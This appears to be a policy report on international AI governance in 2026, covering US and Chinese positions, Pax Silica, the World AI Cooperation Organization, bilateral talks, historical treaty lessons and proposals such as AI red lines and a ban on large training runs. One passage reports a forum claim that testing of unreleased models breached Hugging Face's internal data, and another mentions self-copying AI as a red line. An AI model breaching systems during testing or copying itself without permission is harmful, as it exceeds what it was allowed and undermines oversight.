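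Meanwhile armies have begun to use some of these systems, though probably less widely than *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) suggests. It describes a growing deployment of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and civil wars in Africa, but human pilots fly many of the drones in these wars. Activists quoted by ABC News say that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet in wide use. If they are right, states still have some time to agree on limits before armies come to depend on the weapons. The CCW's members have given themselves until 2028 to produce a draft, and states that accepted any resulting protocol would still have to ratify it.

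## The United States, China and the groupings each leads

Most of the AI industry is in the United States and China, so an agreement that either country rejects loses much of its reach. Neither has a formal veto over agreements on AI in general, unlike at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where any member could block a treaty.

### How much depends on two states

An agreement's reach would depend heavily on whether the United States and China joined. The following figures use the UN panel's data on notable AI models in 2025 and the 500 largest known AI clusters, and assume that an agreement covers every developer and machine in its member states.

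| Who joins | Notable models covered | Computing power covered |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China only | 88% | 90% |
| Every country except China | 67% | 85% |
| Every country except the United States | 45% | 25% |
| Every country except these two | 12% | 10% |

The shares of computing power are rough because they are based on where the machines are, regardless of who uses them. Chinese firms rent computing power in data centres abroad, and the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this on 16 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

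Each country also controls some of the other's supplies. Chinese firms need an American licence to buy advanced Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the best chip they could get was the H200, from Nvidia's second tier, and that they were ordering few while China tried to develop its own chips. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need.

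### The American case against global rules

On 24 September 2025, a day before the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The United States was alone in pushing back against the UN's plans, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*.

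The US administration argues that China has growing influence over international bodies, and that these bodies tend to favour "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values. It also doubts that AI poses a danger that would justify global rules, and Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation". The administration instead wants other countries to adopt American technology and standards, and offers to help partners build their own AI systems on secure American infrastructure.

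Donald Trump's administration has held this position consistently since 2025, although during his first term the United States endorsed the OECD's principles on AI in 2019 and helped to found the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, a year later. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the Global Dialogue first met in July 2026, the American speaker talked about adoption, economic growth and liberty. *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation at his meeting with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November.

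The United States takes the same approach at home. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

The worry about slow institutions is partly justified. David Edelman, a former American official, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that international organisations might find it even harder than national governments to keep up with AI. Chinese influence is a weaker reason for the United States to stay away, because it can't counter that influence if it is absent. CSIS thought the American withdrawal reinforced a leadership vacuum that China seemed ready to fill.

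The administration accepts that foreign AI can be dangerous, so its main disagreement with supporters of a treaty is about the remedy. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. That defence works only while the lead lasts, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Claude Mythos 5 at simulated hacking within months.

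### China's case and its critics

China argues that every country should help write the rules for AI. At the same Security Council debate, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke against "unilateralism and protectionism" and condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", by which he evidently meant American export controls. China warned against leaving AI governance to a club of wealthy nations. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, three days after the American plan, treats the UN as the main place for making rules and links those rules to closing the gap between rich and poor countries.

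That argument appeals to many governments. Before the Global Dialogue met, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions on what the meeting should discuss. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A government with few chips and engineers may reasonably consider falling behind the more immediate problem.

Critics think China mainly wants influence. In CSIS's reading, the Communist Party sees UN governance as a chance to weaken American leadership and win goodwill while the United States withdraws. Setting standards by international consensus would also dilute American influence over them.

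In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 argues that China wants to normalize "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state controls its own digital space. In practice, states exercise this control with little regard for human rights law. In the same collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero says she thinks China wants its open-weight models to become the global default, although offering them for free may leave their developers without enough profit to keep competing.

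China's proposals could be good even if its motives are selfish, so a more useful test is whether it accepts limits on its own developers and army. Internationally, it has mostly avoided them. It endorsed the general declarations at Bletchley, Paris and Delhi, but not the Seoul ministers' statement on risk thresholds or the more specific texts on military AI. The American record on accepting such limits has been no better since 2025.

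Participants at a July 2026 Brookings forum noted that the risk categories in the international safety reports also appear in Chinese AI law. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of human-level AI. The forum's rules kept speakers anonymous, so readers can't tell who held which view.

### Pax Silica

The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding coalition that the State Department coordinates. It began in December 2025 with a declaration on securing the supply of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Signatories agree to work together on the "strategic stacks" of the technology supply chain, but the declaration sets no safety standard for AI models.

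Ten partners joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. That brought the total to 24 signatories. The Netherlands is important because the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips. Taiwan, which manufactures most of those chips, endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

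The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement at the summit in favour of a "pro-growth" approach to AI, as Tanner and colleagues describe it.

The first practical project, a digital system that checks shippers' credentials and records where goods come from, is modest. It is meant to let chips and critical minerals pass through customs faster. The State Department plans to fund three agreements for it, worth $1 million to $50 million each, so at most $150 million in total. A pilot will start with Panama's ports, and other members may follow if it works.

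Participants in the Brookings forum questioned what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public framework or roadmap and little money for its ambitions. After the US government's order against Anthropic's Fable 5, many signatories wanted assurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models, which Pax Silica cannot give because it is a non-binding declaration about supply chains.

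Pax Silica would do little to close the gaps in AI safety even if it achieved all its goals. Control over chips could one day help enforce safety rules, but Pax Silica's members would first have to agree on those rules.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's grouping is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. China proposed it on 26 July 2025, and CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported in mid-June 2026 that the government was still "accelerating the establishment" of it. Accounts differ on whether WAICO already exists because articles from before the July 2026 signing call it "proposed", while many later ones treat it as founded.

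In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, in a decision reproduced in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026).

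Three days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify, that there were now 38 founding members and that work to set up the organisation was continuing, according to 曹 and 孙's report for the state news agency, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Russia's government then accepted the agreement in a decision published on 18 November, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026).

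WAICO's charter enters into force after three ratifications, according to the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026). Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification. By early December, WAICO had founding members and a signed charter, but no third state was known to have ratified or accepted the charter, so it was not yet in force. Because it needs only one more state, it could take effect before the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature 22 months earlier.

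The charter is a treaty that will bind the states that ratify it, but it will require little of them on AI. The clearest duty it imposes on them is to pay annual contributions. WAICO's purposes include widening access to AI and jointly addressing its risks. Its functions include training, matching countries that need technology with those that supply it, and coordinating standards. It covers only civilian AI. None of the articles that Magliveras describes requires a member to test or restrain the models its companies build. On the scales that Abbott and colleagues proposed, the charter would rate high on obligation and low on precision.

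WAICO could become stricter later. Its Council will decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of all members. If all 38 founding members ratify, 26 make a quorum, and at a meeting of that size 18 votes would carry a decision. Magliveras thinks the organisation could adopt binding principles on AI this way, without a new treaty. Any member that disliked them could leave on a year's notice.

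Magliveras also warns that WAICO might start with only three members, so that two would make a quorum and one vote in favour could pass a decision. That would happen only if the other state present abstained, since one vote out of two is less than the required two-thirds. But he is right that such a small organisation would hardly be multilateral.

WAICO's membership is broad but includes few leading developers outside China. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 signatories have nearly half the world's land and people. The signatories include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Participants in the Brookings forum dismissed WAICO as largely an exercise in optics with "few African participants". The claim about African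 participation is wrong, since ten of the original 29 signatories were African.

WAICO's main attraction is practical help. Xi has promised training for developing countries, regional cooperation centres and an AI-powered weather warning system. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO mostly formalises work China already does with individual countries. In her view, Chinese norms may spread more through the models and infrastructure WAICO's members adopt than through its documents. She adds that some leading Chinese models are easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, so WAICO could improve safety by encouraging better testing.

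Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Kenya has signed WAICO's charter and also belongs to the network of testing institutes that includes the United States. Some forum participants feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would together harden the division of AI governance into two camps, but Kazakhstan and Kenya have so far avoided choosing one.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments also negotiate directly. They tried an official dialogue on AI once under President Biden, and Ryan Hass of Brookings, a former official, called it "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing earlier in 2026 to resume official talks.

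Xi visited Washington for three days in September. On 26 September both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

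Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not report that Trump agreed. It still uses the term "artificial intelligence".

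The next day Bessent gave CNBC a considerably different account, saying that the leaders had agreed on a limit for military AI.

| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Not mentioned | Agreed, according to Bessent |
| Safety and human control (November) | Xi calls for coordination | Trump warns against regulation |
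| Action plan for "strategic stability" (November) | Agreed | Not in Bessent's reported remarks |

Bessent's wording varied. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human. The first version would rule out a drone that chooses its own targets, but the other two would allow thousands of such drones if a person ordered the attack.

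The narrower meaning seems more likely, because on the day of the interview the United States was still opposing a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Even that would go further than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement in Lima, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

Bessent could be right despite China's silence, because each government decides what to put in its own summary, but nobody outside the talks can confirm what Xi accepted. Some descriptions of the meeting refer to "minimum guardrails" for AI, a phrase that appears in neither the Chinese account nor Reuters' report of the interview. The incident channel is the firmest result so far, because both governments announced it. No published text of the military understanding had been found by early December.

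### What two governments can and cannot settle

An understanding between the United States and China can take effect immediately, without ratification. It would cover the two countries that matter most in AI, which a treaty among all the others would leave out.

The incident channel could also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. One participant in the Brookings forum said that OpenAI researchers testing unreleased models had recently breached internal data at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If a similar test broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government, and officials could use the channel to explain what had happened. A treaty among other countries couldn't provide such a channel, however many of them joined.

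The United States and China do not need to trust each other for talks on AI to work. Edelman, who takes part in an unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, says it has lasted seven years because of mutual interest. He compares official talks to those between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. Neither government gains if terrorists use AI to make a biological weapon or a machine starts a war by mistake. On these risks, each side may need only some reassurance about what the other will do.

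However, an unwritten promise gives little reassurance if neither side can tell whether the other is keeping it. The understanding Bessent described has no public definition of a "major" action or of human involvement, so an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute could count as involved. Without a text, a later president could deny that the promise existed, and neither army has to show the other anything. So the two armies could keep racing even if both would rather stop, like the distrustful firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

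Relations between the two governments could also worsen quickly. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought new American limits on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal would test relations. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Other states have no part in the understanding, so it does not restrain Russia or Israel, which also oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons. It also gives no say to people elsewhere who are affected by American and Chinese systems, and giving them one was the ethical argument for a wider agreement. The two governments might even settle on rules that suit the leaders in AI and make it harder for anyone else to catch up.

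It also leaves out the companies that build the models. Edelman points out that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, came mainly from private firms, so no government has a monopoly on it. Under the June order, Washington can't require a developer to hand over a model before release or to wait for a licence. It would probably need a new law to promise Beijing that American firms would hold back. American export controls can keep a model from foreign users, but they don't limit what a company trains.

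Participants in the Brookings forum suggested narrower subjects for the two governments, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models or how to report AI risks to the financial system. An agreement on incidents would be useful even without limits on training. For example, if attackers used a model like K3.1 Pro against hospitals in several countries, American and Chinese officials could share what they knew.

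## How treaties and voluntary coalitions have worked in other fields

Most AI agreements are too new to show whether treaties or voluntary coalitions work better, but states have used both for decades to limit pollution, weapons and money laundering. That experience provides a way to test the hypothesis that an agreement's legal form matters less than what happens to states that stay out or cheat.

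### Do treaties achieve their aims?

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, a Canadian specialist in global health law, and his colleagues published the first systematic review of studies measuring the effects of treaties. They searched 11 databases and found 224 quantitative studies among 24,096 records, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the team analysed 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier.

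Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Outside trade and finance, enforcement was associated with better results, but complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, give financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty's bodies as examples of enforcement.

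Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) therefore fails to distinguish two findings when it reports that treaties do better if they "concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms".

This evidence suggests that the Council of Europe's AI treaty, a human rights agreement without sanctions, has poor prospects. It also had many negotiators, and the review found weaker results for treaties negotiated in large forums, perhaps because negotiators dilute a text until everyone can accept it.

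However, the review can't support every conclusion people draw from it. Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* describes it as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly how many treaties exist. The team analysed only the 53 that earlier studies had covered with suitable data. The team also converted the results to z-statistics, which divide an effect by its uncertainty. This puts different outcomes on one scale, but a small effect in a large dataset can score higher than a large effect in a small one.

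The studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with increases in child labour, which is their most striking result but also their least convincing. Every UN member except the United States has ratified it, most of them by 1995, so researchers had almost no non-members to compare with members. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, which might explain why members' records look bad even if the treaty didn't make them worse.

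Other work shows that a treaty's estimated effect depends heavily on which countries its members are compared with. Early studies found that the 1985 Helsinki Protocol on sulphur dioxide had no effect on emissions. A later estimate compared the countries that ratified it with a "synthetic control group", a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match their earlier emissions. After ten years, the members' emissions were 22% lower than the control group's. For two later protocols on other air pollutants, the reductions were 18% and 20%. None of the three protocols had significant sanctions, which is evidence that treaties can have an effect without them. By several estimates, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, reduced carbon dioxide emissions by 7 to 9%, though its later extension has shown no significant effect.

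The evidence that the World Trade Organization (WTO) promotes trade is also less certain than it looks. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (Campos, Larch and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,547 estimates of how the WTO and its predecessor affected trade, drawn from 71 papers. The estimates varied widely in size, and some were negative.

### When states promise what they would have done anyway

Hoffman's team found the largest effects around the time of signing, much smaller ones after ratification and none from entry into force. Poirier thinks this is because negotiations change governments' behaviour by bringing officials together and attracting publicity. But the same pattern would appear if states signed treaties that matched what they already planned to do.

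Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had already raised this problem in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996). They were answering scholars who had observed that states keep most of their treaties without the threat of punishment. These scholars blamed most breaches on vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and recommended technical help and transparency instead of sanctions.

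Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high but disputed that this made enforcement unnecessary. They compared the argument to judging the value of orchestra rehearsals by counting mistakes at concerts. Orchestras in a school district that cut rehearsals may make no more mistakes than those in a district that kept them, simply because they switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose what they commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

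Downs and colleagues defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They modeled two states that each start with tariffs of 100%. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so the other state must threaten to suspend cooperation for longer to deter cheating. A 5% cut requires a threat to suspend cooperation for two periods, and even a threat to end it permanently can sustain a cut of only about 37%.

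Arms control offers some evidence that states break treaties more often when the treaties demand more. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, would have let their nuclear arsenals grow by 50 to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded far more, and states broke it more often. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit.

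This argument is hard to refute, because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, and a sceptic can call any treaty that succeeds without penalties shallow. The air pollution protocols are some evidence against it, since a 22% cut is not trivial. The argument is still a good reason to distrust compliance rates, including those for the Seoul commitments, which some companies had partly met before they signed.

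### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It is the usual example of a treaty that worked. Every UN member has joined, and Earth.Org credits the protocol with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

The protocol drew countries in by restricting trade with nonmembers and by funding developing countries. It forbids members to trade the controlled chemicals with nonmembers, and later restrictions covered products that contain them, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, nonmembers had fewer places to buy or sell, whereas in Barrett's model without penalties, nonmembers do better as membership grows. In 1990, members agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries switch to other chemicals. China and India, which had held out for money, joined in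 1991 and 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion, and developing countries also got extra time to comply, so the trade ban can't be the only reason countries joined.

Members of the Montreal Protocol later filled some of the gaps in what it covered. The first text covered eight chemicals and required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Members now control nearly 100 substances, and they moved up the deadline for rich countries to end almost all CFC production to 1996. A two-thirds vote can tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list, and the result binds all members. An amendment to the Council of Europe's AI treaty, by contrast, takes effect only if every party accepts it.

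Compliance with the Montreal Protocol is unusually easy to check because the gases it restricts end up in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that one CFC was disappearing from the atmosphere too slowly. They later traced about half of the unexplained emissions to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

Downs and colleagues thought the Montreal Protocol was shallow. They cited economists who had concluded that it mostly wrote down cuts that polluters were ready to make voluntarily, and noted that most of the cuts came before ratification. That criticism is fair for the 1987 text but less persuasive for the later rules, which required poor countries to give up CFCs entirely as well, although chemical companies were selling substitutes by then. The trade ban is probably a better explanation for why so many countries joined than for why the first members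 cut their emissions.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has more than 180 members and leaves very little outside its scope. It bans any microbe or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful justification, so it also covers organisms nobody had created in 1972. But it lacks any way to find or punish violators. It has no inspectors, and its permanent office has only a handful of staff. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, but the accused state may hold a veto there. No member used this procedure until 2022, when Russia made accusations against the United States that the Council declined to investigate.

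The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of its three official custodians, but it broke the treaty by expanding its weapons programme after signing. Tens of thousands of people came to work on the programme, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

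American compliance illustrates the selection problem. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little use for biological ones.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits to check compliance. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. Inspections also would not have guaranteed enforcement. As *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out, the international agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites can only report violations to the Security Council, which deadlocked over Syria's use of chemical weapons.

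The convention may still have discouraged some states from starting programmes, although its influence is hard to separate from the weapons' limited military use. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention and a Security Council resolution already provide a legal basis for making companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. A legal requirement would matter because one careless supplier could serve customers whom all the others had refused. But according to the article, states would probably struggle to agree on one.

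### The Financial Action Task Force

The Group of Seven set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and later added terrorist financing to its mandate. The FATF has 40 members. Its standards are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to following them.

The FATF gets results by publishing lists. Assessors from other countries examine each country's laws and how well it applies them. If the weaknesses are serious, the FATF puts the country on a "grey list" for closer monitoring. In the worst cases, such as Iran and North Korea, it asks all countries to take countermeasures. Much of the punishment comes from banks, which check customers from listed countries more carefully or stop serving them. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing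 into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

Governments respond to this pressure, though more by changing their laws than by applying them. The FATF named 23 countries and territories on its first blacklist in 2000 and 2001, and all had changed their rules enough to get off it by October 2006. By the FATF's own count, the share of countries whose laws satisfactorily matched its standards rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% a decade later. The FATF found much less progress in how countries applied those laws.

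The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has persuaded or pressured nearly every country to take part, in a way that many resent. A state outside the FATF has to follow standards it had no vote on or risk losing access to foreign banks. Powerful countries face less pressure. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on revealing who owns companies, but the FATF did not list it. Congress passed a law to fix the problem in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners.

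### The Missile Technology Control Regime

In 1987, seven Western countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding agreement among suppliers that now has 35 members. Members promise to refuse almost all exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms, about the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 kilometres. They apply looser controls to many parts and materials. Each government enforces the rules through its own export laws.

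The regime worked best against countries that needed foreign parts and cared about relations with the West. Argentina was developing a missile called Condor II with help from Egypt, Iraq and European companies. It gave up the project under American pressure in the early 1990s and joined the regime in 1993. South Africa abandoned a rocket that could have served as a missile and joined in 1995. Membership also made trade in space technology easier, which gave countries an incentive to join.

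The regime did much less to restrain suppliers that stayed out. North Korea sold missiles or missile technology to Iran, Pakistan and Syria, among others. China promised to respect the guidelines but is not a member. The members turned down its application in 2004 because of doubts about its exports. American law provides for sanctions on foreign companies that trade in missile technology, but the US government has applied them selectively.

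An outsider can profit from members' restraint, as China did with drones. The regime also covers large drones, and the United States refused to sell armed ones to several Middle Eastern partners. China sold those countries its own armed drones. In 2020 the United States loosened its interpretation of the rules for slower drones, partly to win back customers.

Members have mostly followed the export rules, so the compliance gap has stayed fairly small. The regime narrowed the participation gap by winning over some countries that had wanted missiles, but not the most troublesome suppliers. It deliberately left a large scope gap by allowing members to build any missiles they like for themselves.

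### How much the law adds

These four cases fit the hypothesis. The FATF prompted more changes to national laws than one would expect from a body with no legal authority, and the weapons convention, though binding, could not stop a huge violation by one of its founders. But four cases are a weak test, and the agreements with penalties also had other advantages. The United States and most of the world's large markets backed both the Montreal Protocol and the FATF. CFCs had substitutes, and few governments will openly defend money laundering.

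Binding law can also make penalties easier to impose. World trade rules generally forbid a country to single out another for a trade ban, but a country that does so under a widely supported environmental treaty has a better defence if the other country complains. The FATF also depends on binding law, because its standards shape national rules that banks must obey.

It is also unclear when penalties work. *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (2025) reviewed 37 studies and found that nearly four decades of research had produced no consensus on how the main factors, such as trade links between the sanctioning country and its target, affect whether sanctions succeed.

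### How large a penalty has to be

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) calculated what it would take to overcome free riding on climate change. He proposed a club whose members agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and tested four carbon prices with tariffs from 0 to 10%.

Nobody joined when the tariff was zero. His example of the United States shows why. Suppose the carbon price is $25 a ton and every other rich country has joined. If the United States joins too, it spends $11.9 billion a year on cutting emissions and avoids $10.7 billion in climate damage. If it stays out, it spends $0.3 billion and still avoids $7.3 billion, mostly because of the other countries' cuts.

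| Tariff on outsiders | US net benefit if it joins | US net benefit if it stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

*Billions of 2011 US dollars a year.*

With a 4% tariff, most of the United States' gain from joining would come from taxing imports from the countries still outside. This would earn it $36.7 billion, but the income would shrink as those countries joined. Even without this income, the United States would be better off joining, because it would lose $8.2 billion as a member but $15.6 billion from other members' tariffs if it stayed out.

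The penalty needed to bring regions in rises quickly with the demands on members. At a carbon price of $25, a 3% tariff captured all the potential gains from cooperation. At $50, a 5% tariff was needed to capture nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring every region in. With medium tariffs, the average carbon price worldwide was lower under the $100 target than under the $50 target, because so many regions preferred to pay the tariff.

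Nordhaus optimistically assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. Using a more detailed model of world trade, Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, reached a less optimistic but still positive result. A club of this kind could achieve 33 to 68% of what an ideal worldwide carbon price would, while carbon border taxes, which charge for the emissions behind imported goods, achieved only 3.4%. The club does better because its border taxes are a penalty that a country can escape by joining.

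These numbers do not transfer directly to AI. The $8.2 billion that the United States would lose by joining is about 0.05% of its 2011 GDP. If a government expected restraining AI to cost it 1% of GDP, the penalty would have to be roughly twenty times as severe, and a government that feared military defeat might refuse restraint whatever the penalty.

### How AI compares

| Field | Producers | Visibility | Substitutes | Military value |
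|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Few large firms | High, because the gases reach the air | Good | Low |
| Biological weapons | Many laboratories could make them | Very low | Other weapons | Limited |
| Money laundering | Banks in every country | Partial, through bank records | Cash and informal channels | Low |
| Long-range missiles | Few suppliers at first | High for tests, low for trade in parts | Aircraft and drones | High |
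| Frontier AI | Mostly American and Chinese firms | High for data centres, low for what they run | Depends on the rule | High |

Frontier AI looks most like CFCs in how concentrated its producers are, since a few companies in two countries build most of the leading models. This concentration makes an agreement easier to negotiate if both governments want one, but it makes penalties harder to use because the states that most need to join are also the hardest to punish. The FATF's lists, for example, work on small economies and have never included the United States.

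AI development is harder to detect than CFCs but easier to detect than biological weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers it relatively tractable to verify rules on training runs that need very large numbers of specialised chips. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that most of the specific methods are not yet mature and need substantial time for testing. Monitoring chips would also miss some of the ways AI improves. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that under a cap on computing power, developers would still improve AI by finding better algorithms and training data.

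Whether companies have a substitute to sell depends on what an AI agreement forbids. If it bans the sale of untested models, they can sell tested ones, which customers may even prefer, much as they accepted refrigerators without CFCs. But there is no equivalent substitute if it bans building more powerful models. Export bans have the same weakness as the missile regime's rules on drones, because a foreign customer who can't get an American model can download a Chinese one.

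Comparisons with other fields are least encouraging on military value. States have given up chemicals they could replace and weapons they thought they could do without, but the missile regime's members kept their own missiles. Finke describes AI as combining the risks of nuclear and biological weapons with the economic sacrifice that environmental rules require. A government might therefore see both a military and a commercial reason to stay out of an AI agreement.

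AI also develops faster than any of these fields. Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, and Finke reports that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months. By contrast, the FATF took six years to empty its first blacklist.

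## Proposals for an AI treaty or a coalition with penalties

Governments have not yet signed an AI agreement that penalises states for staying out. Researchers have designed several, along with looser treaties that would start general and grow stricter. The plans differ most over whether the United States and China have to join at the start.

### The red lines deadline

In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa announced at the UN General Assembly. The French centre CeSIA was one of the organisers. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours of AI to prohibit worldwide and how to enforce the bans. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without human permission.

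By early December 2026, governments had not agreed to an AI treaty or a coalition with penalties, and no negotiation was close to producing either. In Geneva in July, António Guterres had named red lines as a priority, but the UN's Global Dialogue can't adopt binding rules. The closest agreement is the US-China understanding on military decisions that Scott Bessent described in November, which has no published text.

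### A ban on the largest training runs

Tens of thousands of people signed another statement in late 2025, calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty to put such a ban into practice. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

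The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and it may use only listed techniques |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
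| More than 10²³, to modify a finished model | Banned |

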